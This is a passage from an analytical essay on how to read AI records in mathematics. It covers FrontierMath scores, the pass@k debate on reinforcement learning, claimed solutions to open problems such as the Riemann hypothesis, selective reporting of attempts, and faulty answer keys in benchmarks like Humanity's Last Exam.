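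GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, six more than the previous record of nine. Those nine were all among the 13 problems that some model had already solved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 and four that no model had solved before, so new problems account for four of the six it added to the record.

This comparison does not separate rare successes from frequent ones. Earlier models may have solved some of the 13 problems on nearly every run, and both earlier and later models would tend to solve the easier problems. A stricter test would compare the next model's results on problems that the earlier model solved only once in, say, 32 attempts with its results on problems that the earlier model did not solve in any of them.

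Running one model several times can reveal problems it solves only some of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in late 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems on each of two runs, but eight in total. On each run, two of the six problems it solved were ones it missed on the other. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4 at least once in ten runs (its pass@10), and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The two versions may not have solved the same problems.

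| Date | Tier 4 problems that any model had solved | Score on a single run |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 | about 5% (best model) |
| Late 2025 | 9 of 48 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| January 2026 | 17 of 48 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| March 2026 | 20 of 48 | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| September 2026, corrected version | all | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The last row uses a different set of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark, which left 41 private problems in Tier 4 and about 285 in Tiers 1 to 3, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That month, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

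A score of 87% in Tiers 1 to 3 means about 248 solved problems, up from the 165 that at least one model had solved by October 2025. At least 83 of the solutions were therefore new. But Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in these tiers since then, so some of the apparent progress may be right answers that the old version would have marked wrong. Nobody can tell how much without a breakdown by problem.

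Tier 4 allows a firmer conclusion. Models had solved at most 20 of the 41 remaining problems by March, so they solved at least 21 for the first time between then and September. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in this tier. Even if all 12 were among those 21, models solved at least nine problems for the first time in those six months without any change to the question or the answer.

So the earlier successes were a good guide to what the next model would solve, but not to how far models would get within a year. Epoch AI rightly presented its 70% as a limit for the models of October 2025, not as a forecast for later ones. It separately projected that a model would score 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026, and one did on the corrected problems.

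A first success also needs checking before it counts as a new ability. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem for the first time, it seemed to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had each solved a problem by the mathematician Jay Pantone using numerical shortcuts he had not intended. After GPT-5.2 Pro's first success on a problem by another author, Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too.

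The last unsolved problem in Tier 4 was also one of Pantone's. henry reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in September 2026 with an approach Pantone found close to his own. Every problem in the tier has now been solved at least once, so there are no first successes left to record. Epoch AI has added a collection of problems that mathematicians have not solved.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only reliability?

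Reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded, which raises its average accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before, and their main evidence is pass@k.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't enable a model to solve new problems. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics problems. According to Zhai and colleagues' summary, the trained model did better when each had a few attempts, but the original model caught up when both had very many. On this view, training raises the probability of solutions that the original model could already produce.

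Average accuracy and pass@100 can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose training changes a model's success probabilities on three problems from 30%, 30% and 2% to 90%, 90% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 21% to 60%, but pass@100 falls from 96% to 67%. The trained model is much more useful for most purposes, but it can no longer solve the third problem.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. The training rewards a model only for solutions it produced itself, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

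Dragoi and colleagues object that many of the original model's late successes may be guesses. One of their test sets consists of probability questions that share only 30 different answers. Guessing at random among the 30 gives a 97% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 100 attempts. The original model, a small one from Alibaba's Qwen family, solved every question at least once in 8,192 attempts.

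The original model again overtook the trained ones at large k on a version of the questions unlike those used in training. But its advantage came from problems that it solved less than 1% of the time. When Dragoi and colleagues required a success rate of 2.5%, its coverage dropped sharply. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, the best training method raised the share of problems solved in at least 20% of attempts (Cover@0.2) from 15% to 34%, and the share solved in at least 80% (Cover@0.8) from 1% to 23%.

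This weakens the argument that training narrows what a model can solve, at least for questions with few possible answers, but it doesn't prove that training adds new abilities. A low success rate doesn't prove that the model guessed, since a model can also succeed less than 1% of the time on a problem that takes a long chain of correct reasoning. Telling the difference requires checking the reasoning. Dragoi and colleagues mention a variant of pass@k, by Wen and colleagues, that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

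Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training does add abilities. They invented four algebraic systems, such as a coded form of addition, so that the models could not have seen the problems before. They trained small models only on single operations and tested them on problems requiring two to five operations in a row.

Wang and colleagues then looked at the problems that a model had failed on all 128 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the problems they solved. Wang and colleagues explain the jump by noting that the success rates of individual steps multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time has a 0.3^5, or 0.24%, chance of completing a five-step problem. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, that chance rises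 to 17%.

Much of the dispute is about what "can solve" means. By the same arithmetic, a model with a success probability of 0.24% has a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond the model if its success probability is below about 2.3%, the limit that the rule of three gives for 128 failures. Someone who counts any probability above zero would say that the model could already solve the problem and that training made it reliable. For a user who can make only a few attempts, the change from 0.24% to 17% is in practice a new ability.

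Training also made the Llama and Gemma models in this experiment worse at some single operations that they had previously done well. This fits the finding that pass@k can fall at large k while average accuracy rises.

Zhai and colleagues studied the same issue in agents that use tools. Their agent, another small Qwen model, answers questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions need two searches in sequence, for example one to find a film's director and another to find the director's nationality. An agent limited to one search can't look up the second fact, however many times it tries, so Zhai and colleagues report results by both the number of search rounds and the number of attempts.

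They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on 100 of these two-step questions, with 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching. The original model did slightly better on a single attempt, at 36% against 34%, but the trained model did better over 64 attempts, at 81% against 77%. The trained model solved five questions that the original never solved, and failed on one that the original solved. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics, where the trained model's lead disappears as the number of attempts grows.

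Six questions are too few to be conclusive. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also tested both models on 100 mathematics problems, which the training had not covered, and each model solved three that the other did not. Failing a question 64 times is also consistent with a success probability of up to 4.6% per attempt, so with more attempts the original model might have solved some of the five questions that only the trained model solved.

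Their comparison with another training method gives stronger evidence. They trained a second copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems. On the two-step test questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitation-trained model never solved, while the reverse was true of only one. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Extra attempts help little when a model repeats the same few approaches, and the imitation-trained model had become much less varied. In 64 attempts at each question, it used an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

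## Records on unsolved problems

Every FrontierMath problem in Tiers 1 to 4 had an author who knew the answer. A problem that nobody has solved sets a higher standard, because a model that solves it has gone beyond everyone who tried. A record here means the hardest previously unsolved problem that any AI model has solved so far. It is a maximum over all models, companies and attempts, including unreported ones.

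Early in 2026, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to describe the hardest mathematics problem that AI could solve. Litt said that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a good baseline and that AI had also helped resolve a few open problems. By the end of November, a mathematician working with an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### From May to November 2026

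The first of the year's famous results came in May, when an AI model disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who was impressed by the result, had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

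By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move every point of a space according to formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. To check a counterexample, a reader only has to compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

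In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems.

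The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is another Millennium problem. It is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had found a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and that two organisations that support Lean and its library endorsed it the next day.

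Claude had attempted the same problem that summer and failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Until then, nobody had excluded zeros from any part of the region except a narrowing sliver at its edge, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the hypothesis. A record that counts only complete solutions would show no progress on the Riemann hypothesis until November 20, although AI had twice improved substantially on the best human results before then.

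### Does fame measure difficulty?

Unsolved problems have no difficulty ratings, so people usually judge a record by how famous the problem was. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) does this systematically, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months before the analysis came out on December 2, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The best single year in that period had four. The earlier average was less than one a year, so the recent pace is more than 60 times as fast.

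Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade, so djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. They also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release, at 78 out of 372. In July it had looked as though AI might owe its success to this technique, since one counterexample can refute a general claim and a computer can try a great many candidates. The unit distance and Jacobian results were both disproofs, and The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more from the last days of that month, of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

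It is harder to say whether the 32 problems were among the most difficult. If many papers mention a problem, many good mathematicians have usually failed to solve it, which is some evidence that it is hard. But papers also mention a problem because other theorems depend on it, or because it is easy to state. An obscure problem may be unsolved only because few people have tried it, or it may be far harder than any famous one.

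OpenAI's October release allows a rough check of whether more important problems are harder for AI. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models' pairwise comparisons to rank problems by importance, with fame as one of the criteria. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's results covered 90 of the 500. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. If these included all 500, the model had some success on 18% of the ranked problems and about 8% of the other 3,500. If OpenAI left some of the 500 out, the difference was even larger. The more important problems were therefore at least twice as likely to yield a result. OpenAI may have spent more computing power on them, and some of the results settle only special cases, but these figures are no evidence that more important problems are harder for AI.

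Ranking solved problems by fame also has a limit, because the record can hardly rise past the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder describes as arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A stronger model could still solve harder problems, but those solutions would get less attention.

### How records rise without any gain in ability

A record can also improve just because people keep trying. Suppose a company gives the same unchanged model one batch of open problems after another, and luck alone decides how hard a problem it solves in each batch. The first batch sets a record automatically. The second beats it half the time. Batch k sets a new record with probability 1/k, because each of the first k batches is equally likely to contain the best result. If no two results tie, the expected number of records in n batches is

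1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If a model never improves, it will still set an average of about 2.9 records in 10 batches, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000. A newspaper that reported each record in a run of 100 batches would therefore publish about five mistaken stories of progress.

With steady effort, such records soon become rare. The last ten of the 100 batches produce only about 0.1 records in total, on average. But the effort spent on open problems has not been steady. If the total number of batches doubles every month, the best result so far is as likely to come from the newest month as from all the earlier ones combined, so each month has a 50% chance of bringing a new record.

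AI models clearly became more capable, and luck and effort can't explain all of the progress in 2026. The best single-run score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in fourteen months, and extra attempts do not systematically raise a single-run score. The records on unsolved problems are consistent with this growth in ability, but we can't use them to tell how large it was without knowing how many attempts were made.

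### Attempts, cost and human help

On August 1, OpenAI published work by an early version of its Astra model that solved or made substantial progress on ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), a software developer, took the $2,000 as a limit for each problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent the money on without success.

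There were certainly some failed attempts. A commenter at Understanding AI recalled that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had mentioned some, including at the Millennium problems. The commenter guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. Ten successes would then mean at least 200 attempted problems, and perhaps more than 1,000. The announcement contained nothing that could have corrected this guess.

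Tao had described the same difficulty in July 2025, when AI companies announced their olympiad medals. He imagined a team leader who submits only the best of the students' solutions and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough, so nobody learns it took part. People who see only the teams that stayed in will overestimate how well students do.

For the October release, OpenAI did publish how many problems it tried: about 4,000, with 372 results, a success rate of 9%. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but add that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. The 9% includes partial results. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved, or about 6% of those it tried, and another 27% are solved in special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

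Failed attempts also raise the cost per result. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of computing on the ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues put the cost of this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. There were nearly eleven attempts for every result, so the cost per result would be about eleven times higher if a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one. The 7/8 theorem on the zeta function did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours.

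The amount of human help also differs greatly between records. Most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof himself. By his account, as summarised by MoveTheNeedle.news, he started with an easier setting and then moved to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a key step towards the end. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more important problem.

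### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists the problems Erdős left unsolved. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, it had 1,179 early in 2026, ranging from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory. They include the unit distance conjecture, the subject of May's most celebrated result, so a count of solved Erdős problems gives that result the same weight as a minor curiosity.

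The word "open" on such a list can also mislead. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement. Finding the papers was useful, since some were obscure, but it tested the model's ability to search the literature, not to solve the problems.

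Lean doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that a group at Google DeepMind solved nine Erdős problems in May 2026 with an agent that checks its proofs in Lean. Such a check shows that a proof is valid, but not that it is the first one published.

Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months before September 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. At that pace, between five and six a month, the next seven months would have added about 39. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) notes that AI tools had helped to solve around 50 by late March 2026. That count was still close to what the old pace would have produced, so the stronger evidence was that AI had solved some of the problems largely without human help.

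### Lists that include the failures

A list drawn up in advance avoids much of this trouble, because the problems that nobody solves stay on it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) measures how fast mathematicians and AI solve problems on existing lists, such as David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900 and Ben Green's more recent list of 100. It calls this a crude metric, but nobody could have chosen Hilbert's problems to suit a language model.

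Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a list of problems for testing AI, early in 2026. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that the unit distance result proved that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The list is meant to answer questions that a single success leaves open, including how significant AI's results usually are. Its problems fall into several tiers of significance, based on mathematicians' opinions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, experts' estimates of how long a suitable person working full time would need to solve each problem range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

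Nobody knew the solutions when Epoch AI chose the problems, but a computer program can check any solution a model proposes. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Finding such a grid may be extremely hard, but a program can compare all the rows in moments. Because solutions must be checked automatically, the first problems leaned towards combinatorics and number theory, and the list excludes questions that need a long written proof, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

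Models soon solved the first problem, a question about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Dahlgren reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all succeeded. By about August 2026, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to the same comment at Understanding AI. OpenAI published its ten results around the same time. Someone who followed only that summer's announcements would have seen AI solve one famous problem after another, but it had solved 6% of the fixed list. The 6% combines all models' results, so a problem counts as solved if any model has ever solved it. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs, so outsiders can make attempts that never become public.

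For First Proof, mathematicians set ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published, so that no model could look up the answers. Some had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In the first round, in February, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI concluded from experts' comments that at least five of the proofs were probably correct, and it withdrew its claim to a sixth, which experts had found to be wrong. Researchers sometimes stepped in to prompt the model, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

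The second round, in June, had independent marking. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the proofs, and that for seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a proof that passed. The rise from five to seven does not measure progress, because the problems were new and the June figure combines four systems.

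Researchers can also publish their own failures. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better solutions by repeatedly rewriting programs, on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. If the researchers had announced only the 23 improvements, readers could not have worked out the 34% success rate.

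| Test | Problems | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 improved results | 34% |
| First Proof, second round, June 2026 | 10 | 7 passed, four systems combined | 70% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, about August 2026 | 50 | 3 solved, all models combined | 6% |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 full or partial results | 9% |

These shares are not a valid basis for ranking the systems, because the problems differ so much and "success" means something different in each row. A comparison over time would require running a new model on the same list with the same number of attempts. Even that works for only a limited period, because published solutions can enter the training data of later models. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), has written that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". His concern was for mathematics, but the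 same scarcity affects anyone who uses open problems as a test.

### Solving and understanding

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they almost always had a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it. A company that rushes to announce solutions may skip all of this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out ten weeks later is the kind of result they were concerned about, because it consists of millions of lines of code with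 no paper to explain them.

More than 7,000 people signed within a week. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) presents critical replies from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Nguyen argued that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. If celebrated problems turn out not to be especially difficult for AI, he wrote, that would itself be a discovery. Doğan agreed that understanding matters more than results, but objected that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing papers efficiently.

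The declaration counts against records as a measure of AI only for some purposes. A valid proof shows that a system can produce that proof, whether or not anyone understands it. It is much weaker evidence that the system can explain the proof's ideas, judge which questions are worth asking or build a theory that others can use, although a human who had proved the same theorem could probably do all three.

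The protest also led to better reporting. OpenAI's response prompted the creation of AGMAI, an independent advisory group of nine unpaid members, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). After a survey with more than 600 replies, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If companies continued, it asked them to publish the prompts, time and estimated cost for each result, and to explain how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. OpenAI's October release, a week later, gave the number of problems attempted and an average computing time, but the prompts for only ten of the results.

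## How chance and error distort results on the hardest problems

A company that publishes all its failed attempts, as AGMAI asked, can still report a false record. A result on the hardest problems depends on a few successes, so one lucky run, marking error or leaked answer can determine it. Any of these may change average accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### More hard problems, higher records

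Suppose a tester sets several problems that are each three units above a model's ability on the Rasch scale. The model has a 4.7% chance of solving each one. Its chance of solving at least one of five is

1 − (1 − 0.0474)^5 = 22%

With 20 such problems, the chance rises to 62%. The same model is almost three times as likely to have a success at that level on the longer test.

There is a general rule behind this. Far above a model's ability, its success probability in the Rasch model falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of difficulty. If a test has n problems in every unit of difficulty and no upper limit, the median result for the hardest problem solved is roughly

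ability + ln(n) + 0.37

With 20 problems per unit, this is 3.4 units above the model's ability. Doubling the number of problems adds 0.7 units. If two equally able models take such tests and one gets four times as many problems, that model has an 80% chance of setting the higher record. Extra attempts at the same problems have a similar effect if their outcomes are independent.

A longer test doesn't make the record, the hardest problem solved, more precise. The middle 80% of possible results covers about 3.1 units of difficulty whether the test has 20 problems or 2,000. By contrast, the standard error of the difficulty threshold halves when the number of problems quadruples.

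### False passes

A false pass is a problem marked as solved though the model did not solve it. Suppose that 50 problems on a test are beyond a model's reach, and that each has a 2% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

The tester will therefore probably report a "hardest problem solved" that the model did not solve. But on a test of 200 problems, the one expected false pass adds only half a percentage point to average accuracy.

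One false pass also moves the threshold little. Suppose the difficulties of the other 150 problems are spread evenly from 3.75 units below the model's ability to 3.75 units above it. The false pass then raises the Rasch estimate by about 0.05 units, less than a quarter of its standard error.

A curve with a separate slope for each model, like METR's, is more sensitive. In the earlier example, the model with a one-hour time horizon failed all eight runs of the 16-hour task. One false pass there would raise its average accuracy from 50% to 52.5% and its 50% horizon from 60 minutes to 72, but lower its 80% horizon from 18 minutes to 16. The longest task it had apparently completed would rise from four hours to 16.

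A constant rate of 2% also understates the error on hard tests, because their answers are harder to check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports on AI validators trained to find errors in mathematical proofs and set to reject no more than about 5% of valid ones. The validators caught 89.6% of the invalid proofs on Putnam100, a set named after an undergraduate competition, but only 62.3% on FirstProof-Eval, which is named after the First Proof research problems. The share of invalid proofs that passed therefore rose from about 10% to 38%. The two sets may differ in more than difficulty, but an increase is what one would expect on harder problems.

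Models also produce fewer valid proofs on hard problems, which raises the share of accepted proofs that are invalid. If half of a model's competition proofs are valid, about 90% of the proofs the validator accepts will be valid. If only 5% of its research proofs are valid, the validator will accept 95% of the valid ones and 38% of the invalid ones, so just 12% of the accepted proofs will be valid. On the hardest problems, most passes could be false even if the validator judges most proofs correctly.

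Human experts are better judges, but they also have to decide borderline cases. In the second round of First Proof, the mathematicians at Harvard passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs fell near that line, so the final scores depended slightly on chance, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. With ten problems, each such decision was worth ten percentage points.

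Programs that mark code can fail in a different way, because they check only what their tests cover. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an audit called UTBoost, which added tests to SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The extra tests exposed incorrect repairs that the original marking had accepted.

### Why hard tests collect faulty answer keys

An answer key can also be wrong in a way that makes a problem look hard. Test makers often keep only the problems that current models fail, and models fail almost every problem whose key is wrong. Suppose 5% of a pool of problems have faulty keys, and models solve 90% of the sound ones. Of every 100 problems, the five faulty ones remain along with 9.5 sound ones, so the faulty share of the new test is

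5 / (5 + 9.5) = 34%

Without better checking, the share of unsolved problems that are flawed, and that nobody can solve, will grow as models improve. If models solved half of the sound problems, about 10% of the unsolved problems would be flawed. If they solved 99% of the sound problems, the share would be 84%.

Shortening an existing test by removing its easy questions can also raise the share of questions with faulty answer keys. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a hard version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm left out the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If two of the 70 had faulty keys and both stayed in, the share of faulty problems would have risen from 3% to 5%. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, Li and Huang (2026) removed 508 of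 3,000 questions from a test on a Chinese system of fortune-telling, 477 of them because all six models had answered correctly. They kept the scores on the original set as a reference and warned that the new scores apply to a selected set of questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors and offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) describe the selection process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the makers rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000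 questions that the models failed. Experts then reviewed these and chose the final set.

If 5% of the 70,000 attempts involved a faulty question and the models failed all of those, faulty questions would have made up 27% of the 13,000. This is a rough illustration, because contributors may have tried several versions of one question. But it shows how much depended on the human review, which was light. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

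FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam when it tried its agent on the test. It then used the agent and outside experts to audit all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (±3.7 percentage points). Research supported only about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*.

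One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, predict that it would be a solid, and do not count it as part of terrestrial matter. To be marked right, a model would have to guess what the question writer had in mind instead of giving a sensible answer.

The makers responded with their own check of a biology, chemistry and health subset, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for calling an answer wrong. Neither figure applies to the whole test, because 41% of it is mathematics, where answers are less likely to depend on conflicting studies.

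These errors remained after an earlier clean-up. In April 2025, three months before the audit, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* announced that its makers had removed every error correctly reported in a public bug hunt.

Seven leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on *HLE-Verified*, a later revision of the test by other researchers, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues had found that most models gave wrong answers with high confidence, and treated this as a failure to recognise the models' own limits. But *HLE-Verified* found that models also tended to be confident on faulty questions, so some of that confidence may have been justified.

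The selection process made low scores hard to interpret as well. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. A model that guessed on all of these and missed everything else could score up to

24% × 1/5 = 4.8%

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. Guessing could have beaten all three, partly because multiple-choice questions were kept only if models did worse on them than chance. The paper introducing the test warns that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

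HLE-Diamond, a later, refined version of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Research communities helped clean up the original questions. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, partly because it used only the text questions from the old test, while HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. A model's higher score on HLE-Diamond may therefore come from better questions, different questions or greater ability.

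### FrontierMath's errors

FrontierMath used professional mathematicians and had fewer problems to check, but its error rate turned out even higher. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* the following May, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. The final figure, given in the corrected version in June, was 42%.

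| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI removed 14% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and less than 2% of those in the other tiers, even though Tier 4 did not have the highest share of errors.

The audit undermines Epoch AI's 2025 conclusion that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. Epoch AI had estimated that at most 70% were within reach, then subtracted 10 points for errors from the other 30%. With fatal errors in a third of the problems, subtracting a third instead of 10 points would leave nothing. Some of the faulty problems were probably among those that models had "solved", so a few sound problems may still have been out of reach, but nobody could have told from the scores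 how many.

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in two Tier 4 problems. The marking program for one was faulty, and when Epoch AI marked the old answers again, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, which is worth 4.2 percentage points on a set of 48 problems. A public problem was also misstated, and several models had been answering it correctly as written, but the official answer was for a different question.

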